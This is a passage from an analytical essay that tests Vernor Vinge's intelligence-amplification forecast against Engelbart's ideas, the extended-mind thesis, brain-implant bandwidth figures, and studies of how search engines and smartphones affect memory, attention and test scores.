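Applying this reading to networks instead of individuals doesn't make it stronger. Vinge wrote in 2005 that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", as one of his reasons for wanting many people to benefit from IA research. If a large group counts as superhuman simply because it knows more than any one member, the Internet scenario had already come true before the Internet existed.

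Search engines can still count as IA despite this objection, because they can belong to the same category as writing and be a real advance on it. But the objection weakens the claim that Vinge foresaw something. Some of his projects could have failed, but mobile access was unlikely to, because industry, as he noted, was already spending heavily on it.

Vinge's defenders could instead say he predicted that the help people got from computers would keep growing until it far exceeded what a 1993 workstation provided. That forecast could have failed, for example if hardware had levelled off as he feared. Confirming it requires measuring, rather than counting phones, how much more a person can do with the newer tools and how close that comes to superhuman ability.

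### Whether AI assistants belong to the AI route

Another form of the objection applies only to AI assistants. They came out of research that aimed to make machines think, so a sceptic can say that they fulfil the AI forecast and that crediting them to IA too counts the same achievement twice.

Historians have long treated intelligence augmentation and artificial intelligence as rival programmes. The Computer History Museum describes an "early fork in the road" between Engelbart and the AI researchers of his day, who wanted to build another intelligence instead of improving human intelligence. List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End*, a 2013 obituary, quotes the journalist John Markoff, who called augmentation "in many ways the polar opposite of artificial intelligence".

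Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, distinguished augmentation from automation by how people use the machine. His example of automation was a computer that prints telephone bills. A shovel and a bulldozer, he wrote, both augment a person's ability to dig, and neither works on its own. An AI assistant that explains a difficult step while its user works through a proof augments the user in this sense. An assistant that takes a short description and returns a finished program, as in Jaana Dogan's account, is closer to the billing computer, though its task is much harder.

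Vinge saw the routes as connected. In his 1993 article he wrote that "AI advances will often have applications in IA, and vice versa", and he told the librarians that developments on the different paths were "concurrent and interacting". This is a good answer to anyone who excludes assistants because of the laboratories they came from. Banks and hospitals also use technology that began as military research, and its origin doesn't make their use military. But Vinge's answer doesn't establish whose ability produces the result, which depends on how much the person still contributes.

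The answer is also a problem for Vinge's claim that IA is easier than AI. He argued that engineers could build on a working human mind without first learning how to make one. If the most powerful amplifier turns out to be a program that does much of the reasoning itself, IA had to wait until AI researchers had solved much of the harder problem.

Vinge also did not think that people could keep such a program as a tool indefinitely. He wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, which implies that an assistant that surpassed its user in everything would no longer be an assistant.

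### Sterling's verdict in 2013

Twenty years after Vinge's paper, his fellow science fiction writer Bruce Sterling pronounced the Singularity a failed idea. "It's just not happening," he wrote in a short essay for Edge (2013), a website on which scientists and writers answer a yearly question. He gave several reasons:

- Computer hardware was not accelerating beyond all hope of control.
- People were no closer to "self-aware" machines than they had been in the 1960s.
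- A Singularity had no business model, and no powerful group wanted to bring one about. Kurzweil, its chief evangelist, had just taken an ordinary engineering job at Google, a commercial firm that would never pay for the end of the human era.

Later events have undermined the argument about business the most. Google bought the AI company DeepMind the year after Sterling wrote, and by 2026 DeepMind's founder was among those who thought the Singularity had begun or was close. Some of the most powerful firms in the world are now pursuing superhuman intelligence, whether or not they achieve it.

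The claim about machines has held up nearly as poorly. Nobody has settled whether any AI system is self-aware, but programs that converse, reason and write software are far beyond anything from the 1960s. Sterling's point about hardware was never a good test, because when Vinge wrote of a runaway beyond control, he was describing what would happen after superhuman intelligence was created, and in 2013 his forecast window still had 17 years left.

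Sterling also used Vinge's own words against him, writing that people were getting the "glut of technical riches never properly absorbed" that Vinge had expected if there was no Singularity. This part of the verdict has held up better, because the developments that have damaged Sterling's case all came from AI. They don't show that people with phones or search engines had become superhuman, so someone who thinks Sterling was wrong about the Singularity can still think he was right about the gadgets of 2013.

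### What Engelbart wanted and how much of it he saw

These tests apply only to Vinge's forecasts. Engelbart never promised superhuman people, and his definition of augmentation is the best support for saying that today's tools count. But he thought the world had carried out very little of his programme.

In December 1968, Douglas Engelbart demonstrated text editing, links between documents, shared files and video conferencing to about 1,000 people in San Francisco. All of these are now ordinary. Valerie Landau, who worked closely with him for many years, writes in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* that she asked him in 2006 how much of his vision people had achieved. He answered, "About 2.8 percent." Four years later he gave a half-joking figure of 3.6 per cent, according to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*.

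In a tribute written when Engelbart died in July 2013, Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces, argued that praising Engelbart for the mouse or video conferencing is like crediting the inventor of writing with the pencil. Lloyd (2013), in *Remembering Doug Engelbart, 30 January 1925*, reproduced the passage in which Victor called "What did he build?" the least important question to ask about Engelbart and "What world was he trying to create?" the most important. In an excerpt from the same tribute in Business of Software's *RIP Doug Engelbart*, Victor complained that technology writers "see everything as a technology problem", when Engelbart had devoted his life to a human problem.

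If Victor is right, showing that people now have the devices Engelbart described proves little, because what matters is whether groups have become better at solving hard problems together, an ability Engelbart called Collective IQ. In his 2003 paper, Engelbart explained why he thought they had not improved nearly enough. He acknowledged "enormous strides" since the 1950s, but illustrated what was still missing with a network of disaster response organisations. Its members found computers very useful, yet had great difficulty finding one another's information and using it across different systems. They exchanged e-mail in a chaotic flow that nobody could turn into a clear picture of the situation.

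He blamed markets and a preference for products that beginners could use at once. He pointed out that a tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, but people who learn to balance on two wheels gain much more. He was especially disappointed that a leading search website had decided not to offer some of its more powerful tools because users had found them hard in tests. Computerworld reported that he told a conference in 2004 that the standard windows-and-icons interface had crippled the effort to augment human ability.

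Engelbart's percentages are not measurements, and he was judging the world against his own system, which had lost out to simpler products. Others have been more generous. *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom* presents Wikipedia and other wikis as the kind of new collective ability he had in mind, though it adds that these examples are 20 years old. Engelbart himself said that the Web had brought computers closer to helping people collaborate. A List Apart reported that students gave mixed answers when a teacher of computing history asked whether phones and the Internet had achieved his vision. Some cited the Internet's effect on how well people reason, but they disagreed about whether it helped.

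Engelbart died before AI assistants arrived, and they challenge his belief that the tools which augment people most also take the most training. A beginner can get substantial help from an assistant by asking in plain language. Engelbart's distinction between augmentation and automation still applies to that help. If the assistant solves the problem while the user waits, the user has an answer, but Engelbart would want to know whether the people involved had become any better at solving the next one.

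## Whether a device outside the body can be part of a person's mind

Kurzweil called smartphones "part of who we are", and Musk has told audiences that a phone makes its owner a cyborg. It matters whether these remarks are literally true, because Vinge wrote that the users of intimate interfaces would themselves be superhumanly intelligent, not just better equipped. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, the owner in some sense knows what it stores, rather than merely knowing where to look, as they would if the phone were only a tool.

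### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defended the first view. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into slots. Imagining a shape turned 90 degrees takes about a second. Choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about three-tenths of a second, so players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argued that if the implant's work is part of that player's thinking, then so is the rotation done by pressing the button. Objecting that the button is outside the skull doesn't refute this, because the dispute is about whether thinking can take place outside the skull.

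They generalized from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. An opponent can reply that an implant's rotations aren't the player's thinking either. The principle can therefore persuade only people who would count the implant's rotations as thinking, but they include anyone who expects a brain-computer interface to make its users more intelligent.

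The best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

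They did not think that everything a person writes down becomes a belief. They picked out four features of Otto's case:

- Constant availability: the notebook is always there, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic trust: he accepts what he finds without checking it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

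Clark and Chalmers considered the first three crucial and the fourth open to debate, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also didn't require constant access. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, just as Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep.

### How today's tools do on the four conditions

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", unless a user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They allowed that certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. Such a user now seems fairly ordinary, so the conditions are worth applying again.

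| Condition | Search engine | Smartphone, for its owner's notes, contacts and calendar | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Passes for habitual users with a connection | Passes | Passes for habitual users with a connection |
| Easy access | Mostly passes, though the user must choose among results | Passes | Passes, since the user can ask in plain language |
| Automatic trust | Passes for simple facts, fails when the user compares sources | Passes | Fails for careful users |
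| Past endorsement | Fails for pages the user has never read | Passes | Fails for new answers, passes for facts the user asked it to store |

The case for counting a smartphone as part of its owner's mind is strongest when the owner uses it as Otto used his notebook. Information that comes through the phone's browser or AI assistant has to qualify separately.

Chalmers wrote, "The iPhone is part of my mind already," in his foreword to Clark's book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). He had owned the phone for a month, and it stored phone numbers he would once have memorised, along with his favourite dishes at a local restaurant. If Clark was right, he argued, implanting the phone in his brain would only speed up the processing and free his hands. The stored numbers and dishes meet all four conditions. He also mentioned using Google to settle arguments, which is a weaker example because he had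 not accepted the answers beforehand.

Trust is harder to justify for a phone than for Otto's notebook, which no one rearranges to sell him something. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* points out that people who extend their minds into phones rely on things that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own purposes. Availability also depends on other people. New Scientist reported Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services become unavailable, for example in a power cut.

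### The difference between using a thing and containing it

The American philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the most influential objection, notably in their book *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They accused Clark and Chalmers of inferring that an object is part of a person's thinking merely because the person is closely coupled to it. Elsewhere, they ridiculed this inference by asking why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician.

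Clark replied by replacing the pencil in the example with a neuron. No single cell in a monkey's visual cortex thinks that it sees a spiral, yet the cell is part of the system that does the seeing. Clark was claiming that a notebook can likewise be part of a larger system that thinks, not that coupling makes the notebook itself think.

Adams and Aizawa also proposed a test for what belongs to a mind. They said thinking involves states that mean something in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Clark answered that some thoughts inside the head fail this test too. Someone who solves a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles uses a diagram whose meaning depends on convention, but the imagining is surely part of the thinking.

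Clark's reply about the neuron answers the charge of bad logic, but it doesn't show that Otto's notebook is more like a neuron than like a pencil. Someone can accept every fact about Otto and still prefer the more modest view that the mind depends heavily on its surroundings, but that they are not literally part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this view embedded cognition. No experiment obviously distinguishes it from Clark's view, since both predict that Otto will reach the museum with his notebook and get lost without it.

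Otto's notebook meets Engelbart's definition of augmentation whether or not it counts as part of his mind. That question matters more for Vinge's forecast, because the answer affects whether the intelligence belongs to the user.

### Language models as parts of a mind

Clark extended his view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. He argued that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems, which draw on resources both inside and outside the brain. In response to fears that AI will make people passive, he cited research on the board game Go, which found that human players made more original moves after programs began beating the best players, and that they were not simply copying the machines. He thought people would need to learn to judge well when to rely on AI. In an interview that Downes quoted, Clark said that outside information counts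 as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with the knowledge in the biological core, and he expected more personalised AI to make this routine.

The requirement of automatic trust is the main obstacle to counting a language model as part of its user's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Otto doesn't check his notebook, whereas the user of a language model ought to check its answers. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". Oddly, a user who accepts every answer meets the requirement, and so has a better claim to an extended mind than one who checks them.

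A defender could reply that we sometimes doubt our memories and check them against a diary, yet still regard them as ours. But we usually trust our memories, whereas users of an AI assistant should normally check its answers whenever they matter, at least on subjects where they have no good reason to think it reliable.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for systems that extend a person's abilities without requiring the person to trust them automatically. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts to its user and can do demanding work by itself. This makes it more useful, but the user may become dependent on it, lose the ability it extends, or be manipulated by someone through it.

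Some philosophers doubt that "extension" is the right word. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a category between intention and extension, using drawing and writing as examples. When a writer accepts a suggested sentence halfway through a paragraph, the suggestion helps to settle what the writer is going to say, whereas Otto used his notebook to retrieve what he had already recorded.

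Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, worry that generative AI will replace students' thinking instead of extending it. On their account, the same program can leave students active or passive. If so, whether an AI assistant is part of a user's mind depends on the person and the task, and a single conversation may contain both kinds of use.

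### Why an extended mind need not be superhuman

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's extended mind does no more than Inga's ordinary one, and probably works more slowly. Counting the notebook as part of his mind explains how he lives a fairly normal life, but it doesn't make him unusually capable. The thesis is about what belongs to a mind, and a mind can have many parts without being very intelligent.

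Applying the four conditions also does little to confirm Vinge's forecast. The addresses, appointments and notes that people have chosen to save can count as part of the mind under these conditions, but they amount to a better memory, not a superhuman intellect. The conditions mostly exclude the billions of pages a user has never read and the new solutions an AI assistant produces, which are what would make the user superhuman if anything could.

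If the conditions were relaxed enough for an AI assistant to qualify, the combined mind might be very powerful, but the person's place in it would be uncertain. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark as writing that in an extended mind the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element". A person who types one sentence and accepts a finished program is hardly the most active element. The review also considers the reverse arrangement, in which a machine's thinking extends into the people connected to it. That is closer to Vinge's Internet scenario than to a person whose own intelligence has grown.

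### Whether the connection is too slow

Musk complains that the phone's link to the brain is too slow. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that if an AI could communicate at terabits per second and a person at only bits per second, conversing with the person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI.

A slow connection does not by itself put the phone outside the mind. Clark and Chalmers considered this objection and imagined Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. Lucy takes longer to recall the museum's address, but she still believes it is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say so only if she had to struggle for the information and often failed to get it. Speed may still limit what a person and a computer can do together, and Musk's argument is better understood as a claim about that limit.

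Engineers measure the speed in bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits pick out one option from about a thousand. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this measure to estimate how fast people think and act. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is predictable enough that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

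The same calculation works for someone typing 40 words a minute:

40 words × 5 characters ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 3.3 characters per second, or about 3.3 bits per second

Counting the space after each word as a sixth character raises the result to 4 bits per second. Speaking at 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second. A phone owner can therefore send information three or four times as fast by dictating as by typing, without surgery.

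People take in information at about the same rate as they act on it. This counts against a reply Musk might make, that speech is slow too because the mouth is a bottleneck like the fingers. If slow muscles were the problem, perception ought to be much faster than movement. Zheng and Meister tested this with tasks in which people take in information before they have to act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. In a recent world record, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and said that he could use a telephone instead.

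Zheng and Meister's figure is rough. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls it contested and cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. Zheng and Meister also list that estimate, along with 28 to 45 for reading. The results differ partly because researchers make different assumptions about how well a listener or reader can predict what comes next. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle also puts the bottleneck below 50 bits per second, although he heads the implant company Paradromics and has a commercial interest in fast connections. Musk thought in his 2024 interview that implants might reach a megabit per second within five years, which is 20,000 times as fast as 50 bits per second.

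These measurements all come from people using their natural bodies and senses, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the size of any such stream is an open empirical question, but gives a better reason to doubt that an implant could turn it into much faster communication. People use "bandwidth" to mean how many signals an implant can record, how many brain states a computer can tell apart, or how much a person can choose and confirm as a message. More electrodes directly improve the first. But a brain may prepare several words when the person says only one, so even if an implant reads them all, the person still has to decide which to send.

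Another difficulty is that Musk himself estimated on the podcast that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. If so, their existing channels are idle most of the time, and a faster one would help only when they have more to express than they can say. A person's output rate is also a poor measure of what the person and an AI assistant can accomplish together, because a request for a computer program may contain fewer than a hundred bits and the assistant can return thousands of lines of code.

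In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeated the point he had made with Sandberg, that healthy people can get most of an implant's benefits without surgery. He added that the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex interprets. He thought the limit was how quickly the brain could make sense of information, and that a faster connection would not change this. He concluded that implants were unlikely to make people superhuman.

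### Brain implants in 2026

Brain implants in 2026 transmit data at well under 100 bits per second, the slower of the two speeds Vinge gave in 1993 for links to the brain, although they have become very useful to patients.

Zheng and Meister converted an earlier record, 90 characters of imagined handwriting a minute, into 1.5 bits per second. They also cited an implant that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same method. In November 2026 a Shanghai team announced a faster result in Mandarin. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, communicated at about 80 characters a minute with above 95 per cent accuracy when she tried to speak aloud, and at about 110 with above 90 per cent accuracy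 when she spoke silently.

A Chinese character carries much more information than an English letter, so the rule of one bit per character does not apply. A generous estimate of 10 bits per character gives a ceiling of about 18 bits per second for silent speech. The true rate is lower because context makes characters easier to predict.

| Connection | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting | 1.5 |
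| Typing at 40 words a minute | 3 to 4 |
| Implant decoding English speech at 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Speaking English at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Implant decoding silent Mandarin speech, 2026 | At most 18 |
| Vinge's slower link | 100 |
| Vinge's link through the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |

The last row of the table describes information going into the brain, while the implants in the table read information coming out. Progress on sending information in has been much worse. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient who received one remained legally blind. Even a perfect link at Vinge's speed would carry about a hundredth of what they estimate a healthy optic nerve can carry, and its user would still extract only tens of bits per second from the picture.

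Reliability has improved more than speed. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who has used a speech implant independently every day for two years and works full time with it. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its Connexus implant had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

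Neuralink announced in late November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant, the kind of large study that companies use to seek approval for a product (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*; Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then. Silverman stresses that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant, which Neuralink still can't market to patients.

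All of these projects aim to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Musk told the podcast that Neuralink would eventually try to let its patients communicate faster than healthy people, but no speech implant has yet achieved this. For now, a healthy person can communicate with a computer faster by talking to a phone than by using an implant.

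## What search engines and smartphones did to people's thinking

Healthy people still get more from a phone than they would from an implant, so the best evidence of progress in intelligence amplification is the effect of phones and search engines on their users. A search engine meets Engelbart's definition of augmentation if people deal with questions better when they have one. The definition doesn't cover how well they do without it. Researchers have studied both aided and unaided performance, though psychologists have looked harder for losses than for gains.

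### Answering questions on the Web and in a library

Chen, Jeon and Kim (*A day without a search engine*, 2013) measured the gain from Web search by having people look for answers either on the Web or offline. According to IGERT, a US programme for training researchers, the offline searchers used an academic library. Chen and her co-authors drew some questions at random from queries to a major search engine. Because such queries might favour the Web, they added questions from the Internet Public Library, an online reference service.

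| Measure | Web | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found an answer | 100% | 87 to 90% |
| Average time, search-engine questions | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Average time, reference questions | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Factual answers that were correct | 66% | 43% |

For questions that people answered both on the Web and in the library, the Web was two to three times as fast. The averages therefore leave out the questions that library users could not answer.

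Web users also answered more of the factual questions correctly, so their speed didn't make them less accurate. But although every Web search produced an answer, about a third of the factual answers were wrong. Independent raters found the library's sources more trustworthy and the Web's more relevant. Their overall ratings were higher for the library's sources on the reference questions and did not differ significantly on the search-engine questions.

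Chen and colleagues had drafted the paper by November 2010, so their figures may not fit today's search engines. People who are used to searching online may also be slow in a library, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, this is substantial augmentation as Engelbart defined it. The improvement was in looking things up, and the experiment did not test whether people could do anything more difficult with what they found.

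### Remembering where instead of what

Quick access to information might stop people from remembering what they can look up. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments and found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where to find it. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who expected the computer to keep the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them.

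Leaving remembering or reasoning to a tool is called cognitive offloading, and it isn't obviously a loss. Couples and colleagues have always divided up the work of remembering. Someone who knows which folder holds an address can still look it up, as Otto did with his notebook, without memorising it. The drawback appears when the folder is out of reach, or when someone needs several facts in mind at once to notice a connection between them.

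Another of the four experiments tested whether difficult questions make people think of the Internet. Hesselmann (2020) describes the procedure in *No conclusive evidence*. People answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions. Then, while holding a six-digit number in memory, they pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue. If the hard questions had made them think of the Internet, a word such as "Google" should distract them and slow their response to its colour. Sparrow and her co-authors found this pattern in a small sample of undergraduates.

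In 2018, a team that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* ran this experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. Betsy Sparrow objected that the team had shown each word too often and had asked people to memorise a number once per block instead of before every word. She also thought the computer terms were out of date, since she had run the original in 2006 with words such as "Altavista" and "Netscape".

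Hesselmann changed the design to meet these objections. After hard questions, his participants took about as long to respond to Internet words as to other words (821 and 825 milliseconds), and the data were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. He had planned to include adults of all ages but dropped those over 44 after seeing the age distribution, which left 89 people. That weakens the result a little, but after two failed replications it is unwise to rely on the original. Neither replication tested the claim that people remember less of what they expect to find again, so that claim has to be judged on other evidence.

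In their review *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants in all. They measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They called the overall effect moderate, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38. The top figure is so large that it probably reflects something peculiar to one study.

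More seriously, the comparisons measure different things. Those that Gong and Yang group under cognitive load include an experiment on having a smartphone available and a trial of smartphone-based memory training for older adults. Another group, with an average effect of 0.91, measures how highly people rate their own minds. The cognitive measurement group averaged 0.56, but its margin of error included zero. The review is reasonable evidence that Internet use is connected to people's habits of thought, but it doesn't show how much less people remember because of search engines.

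### Mistaking the Internet's knowledge for one's own

People who wrongly believe they remember a fact that is only on their phone may not bother to check it when it matters.

Matthew Fisher, then a doctoral student in psychology at Yale, ran nine experiments on this mistake with two colleagues in 2015. People considered questions such as how a zipper works. Half of them looked up the answers online, and the researchers gave the other half the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the colour-naming result.

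Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether people judge their own knowledge accurately after using Google by comparing their predictions with their scores. Reynolds (2021), in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that people who used Google for a general knowledge test got more answers right than people who relied on memory. They then predicted that they would also do better on a second test without Google, but they did no better. The mistake was clearest for questions of medium difficulty. People can probably tell whether they know the answer to an easy question.

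Ward found two ways to remove the illusion. People who wrote down their own answer before searching were less confident in their memory than those who went straight to Google. People who had to wait 25 seconds for each set of results were no more confident than people who had not searched at all, according to *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Ward's business school, Texas McCombs.

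The delay matters for Vinge's forecast because he wanted access to information to be as fast as natural memory. Ordinary search is apparently fast enough for people to confuse it with memory, at least for short factual questions. In a later experiment, Ward gave people 50 questions to answer with Google or Wikipedia, then mixed in 20 new ones and asked where each answer had come from. Texas McCombs reports that Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to credit themselves with answers they had found online.

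These people's predictions were mistaken because Ward had told them that they would have no outside help on the second test. A defender of the extended mind could argue that the phone's knowledge was theirs as long as they had the phone, but that might only excuse someone who says "I know that" with a phone in hand.

Reynolds quotes a more hopeful suggestion from Ward, that people and the Internet might together form an "Intermind", a thinking entity "more and greater than the sum of its parts". This resembles the "combination organism" that Vinge hoped designers would make out of groups and their software. Ward's experiments show that people already blur the boundary between themselves and the Internet, but not that the combination thinks any better than a person who has looked something up.

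### The phone on the desk

With smartphones, people carry a search engine everywhere, along with much else. Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) asked in *Brain Drain* whether a phone takes up some of its owner's mental capacity even when nobody is using it. They reasoned that the effort of ignoring something so interesting leaves less capacity for the task at hand.

"Brain Drain", a 2017 paper, describes an experiment in which researchers had 520 students silence their phones and leave them face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. The students then did arithmetic while remembering strings of letters, a test of working memory, and completed visual patterns, a test of reasoning. Students whose phones were in another room did better than those with phones on the desk. The effect was small, with the phone's location accounting for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in scores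 on each test. Most students thought the location had made no difference to them.

In another experiment with 275 students, Ward and colleagues again found that working memory differed with the phone's location. Whether the phone was switched on made no difference, so incoming messages can't have been the cause. The phone's location did not affect sustained attention, the ability to stay focused on a task. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated this experiment with the same tests and conditions and found no difference in either ability.

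Several teams have since pooled the studies:

- Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, combined 22 studies and found an overall loss of 0.14 standard deviations. The loss in memory was 0.23, and they found no significant loss in attention or general performance. They included studies in which people were using their phones, so their average isn't a clean measure of the phone's presence.
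- Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran six meta-analyses covering 7,093 people and found an effect only on working memory, smaller than the theory had suggested. He warned that most studies were too small to settle the matter.
- Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, combined 33 studies of 4,368 people and found an average loss of 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

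On an intelligence test scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, Böttger's overall effect would equal about two points and Hartanto's less than a third of a point. Ward told Scientific American that Parry's work supported the idea that phones interfere with working memory in particular, which is a fair reading of Parry's results but not of Hartanto's. If the effect exists, it is small, and putting the phone in another room was enough to avoid it in Ward's experiments.

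### Two weeks without mobile Internet

Phones are silent and off limits in the laboratory, but in ordinary life people use them for hours a day. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev, Ward and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call and text, and could go online with a laptop or tablet.

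The researchers randomly assigned people to start the block immediately or after two weeks. Those who started immediately cut their average screen time from 314 minutes a day to 161. Their sustained attention improved on a computer test while the waiting group's stayed the same, so practice at the test probably doesn't explain the improvement. The waiting group improved by a similar amount after it started the block.

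Castelo and colleagues estimated that attention improved by 0.23 across the two groups combined, which they say is about the same size as ten years of age-related decline. The figure is the average change relative to how much the changes varied from person to person, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for phones on desks. Well-being and mental health improved by more.

The trial is better evidence about daily life than the laboratory studies, but it has limits. Only 266 people set up the app, and only 119 kept the block running for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis kept people who did not comply, so that it would not compare only the most determined, but it left out anyone who missed one of the three rounds of measurement. Participants also knew whether they were blocking the Internet, and those who expected to benefit may have tried harder on the attention test.

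The results don't fit well with Vinge's praise of smartphones. People's attention improved when the app blocked the internet on their phones, though they could still use it on computers. The most likely reason has more to do with how people spend their time on phones than with access to information. During the block, they spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing other people, slept slightly longer, and consumed less media.

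The phone could still be a useful amplifier despite these findings. Castelo and colleagues measured attention and mood, not how well people found their way around a strange city or settled a question away from their desks. Someone could lose a little concentration to a phone and still get more done with it than without it, but the researchers didn't measure that net effect.

### What happened to test scores

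If billions of people had become more intelligent, the change might show up in tests given to large populations. Average intelligence test scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Most of that rise came before search engines existed, so neither they nor smartphones can have caused it.

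In several rich countries, the rise in intelligence test scores later stopped or reversed. The Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose up to the men born around 1975 and then fell. Norway tested these men at about 18 or 19, so the decline began in the early 1990s, before Google existed and well over a decade before the iPhone. Search engines and phones therefore did not start the decline, though they may have affected the later groups. Scores also fell among brothers within the same families, which suggests the cause was something in their surroundings rather than a change in which families were having children.

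American results from the smartphone years are mixed. Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon examined online tests that almost 400,000 adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, visual patterns, and letter and number series, but rose in the later years for mentally rotating objects. But the participants were volunteers who found a website, so a change in who volunteered could look like a change in ability.

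The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses more representative samples. It tests people aged 16 to 65 on literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. In December 2024 the OECD published results for about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. Over roughly the previous decade, while smartphones became nearly universal there, literacy improved significantly only in Denmark and Finland. It stagnated or fell everywhere else with comparable results. Numeracy held up somewhat better.

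These results count against any claim that the new tools had greatly improved unaided reading or reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that the tools did harm. Over the same years, populations aged, people migrated, schools changed and a pandemic interrupted education. Phones also spread almost everywhere at about the same time, so there is no similar country without them to use for comparison. Other changes could equally have masked a benefit or a harm from phones.

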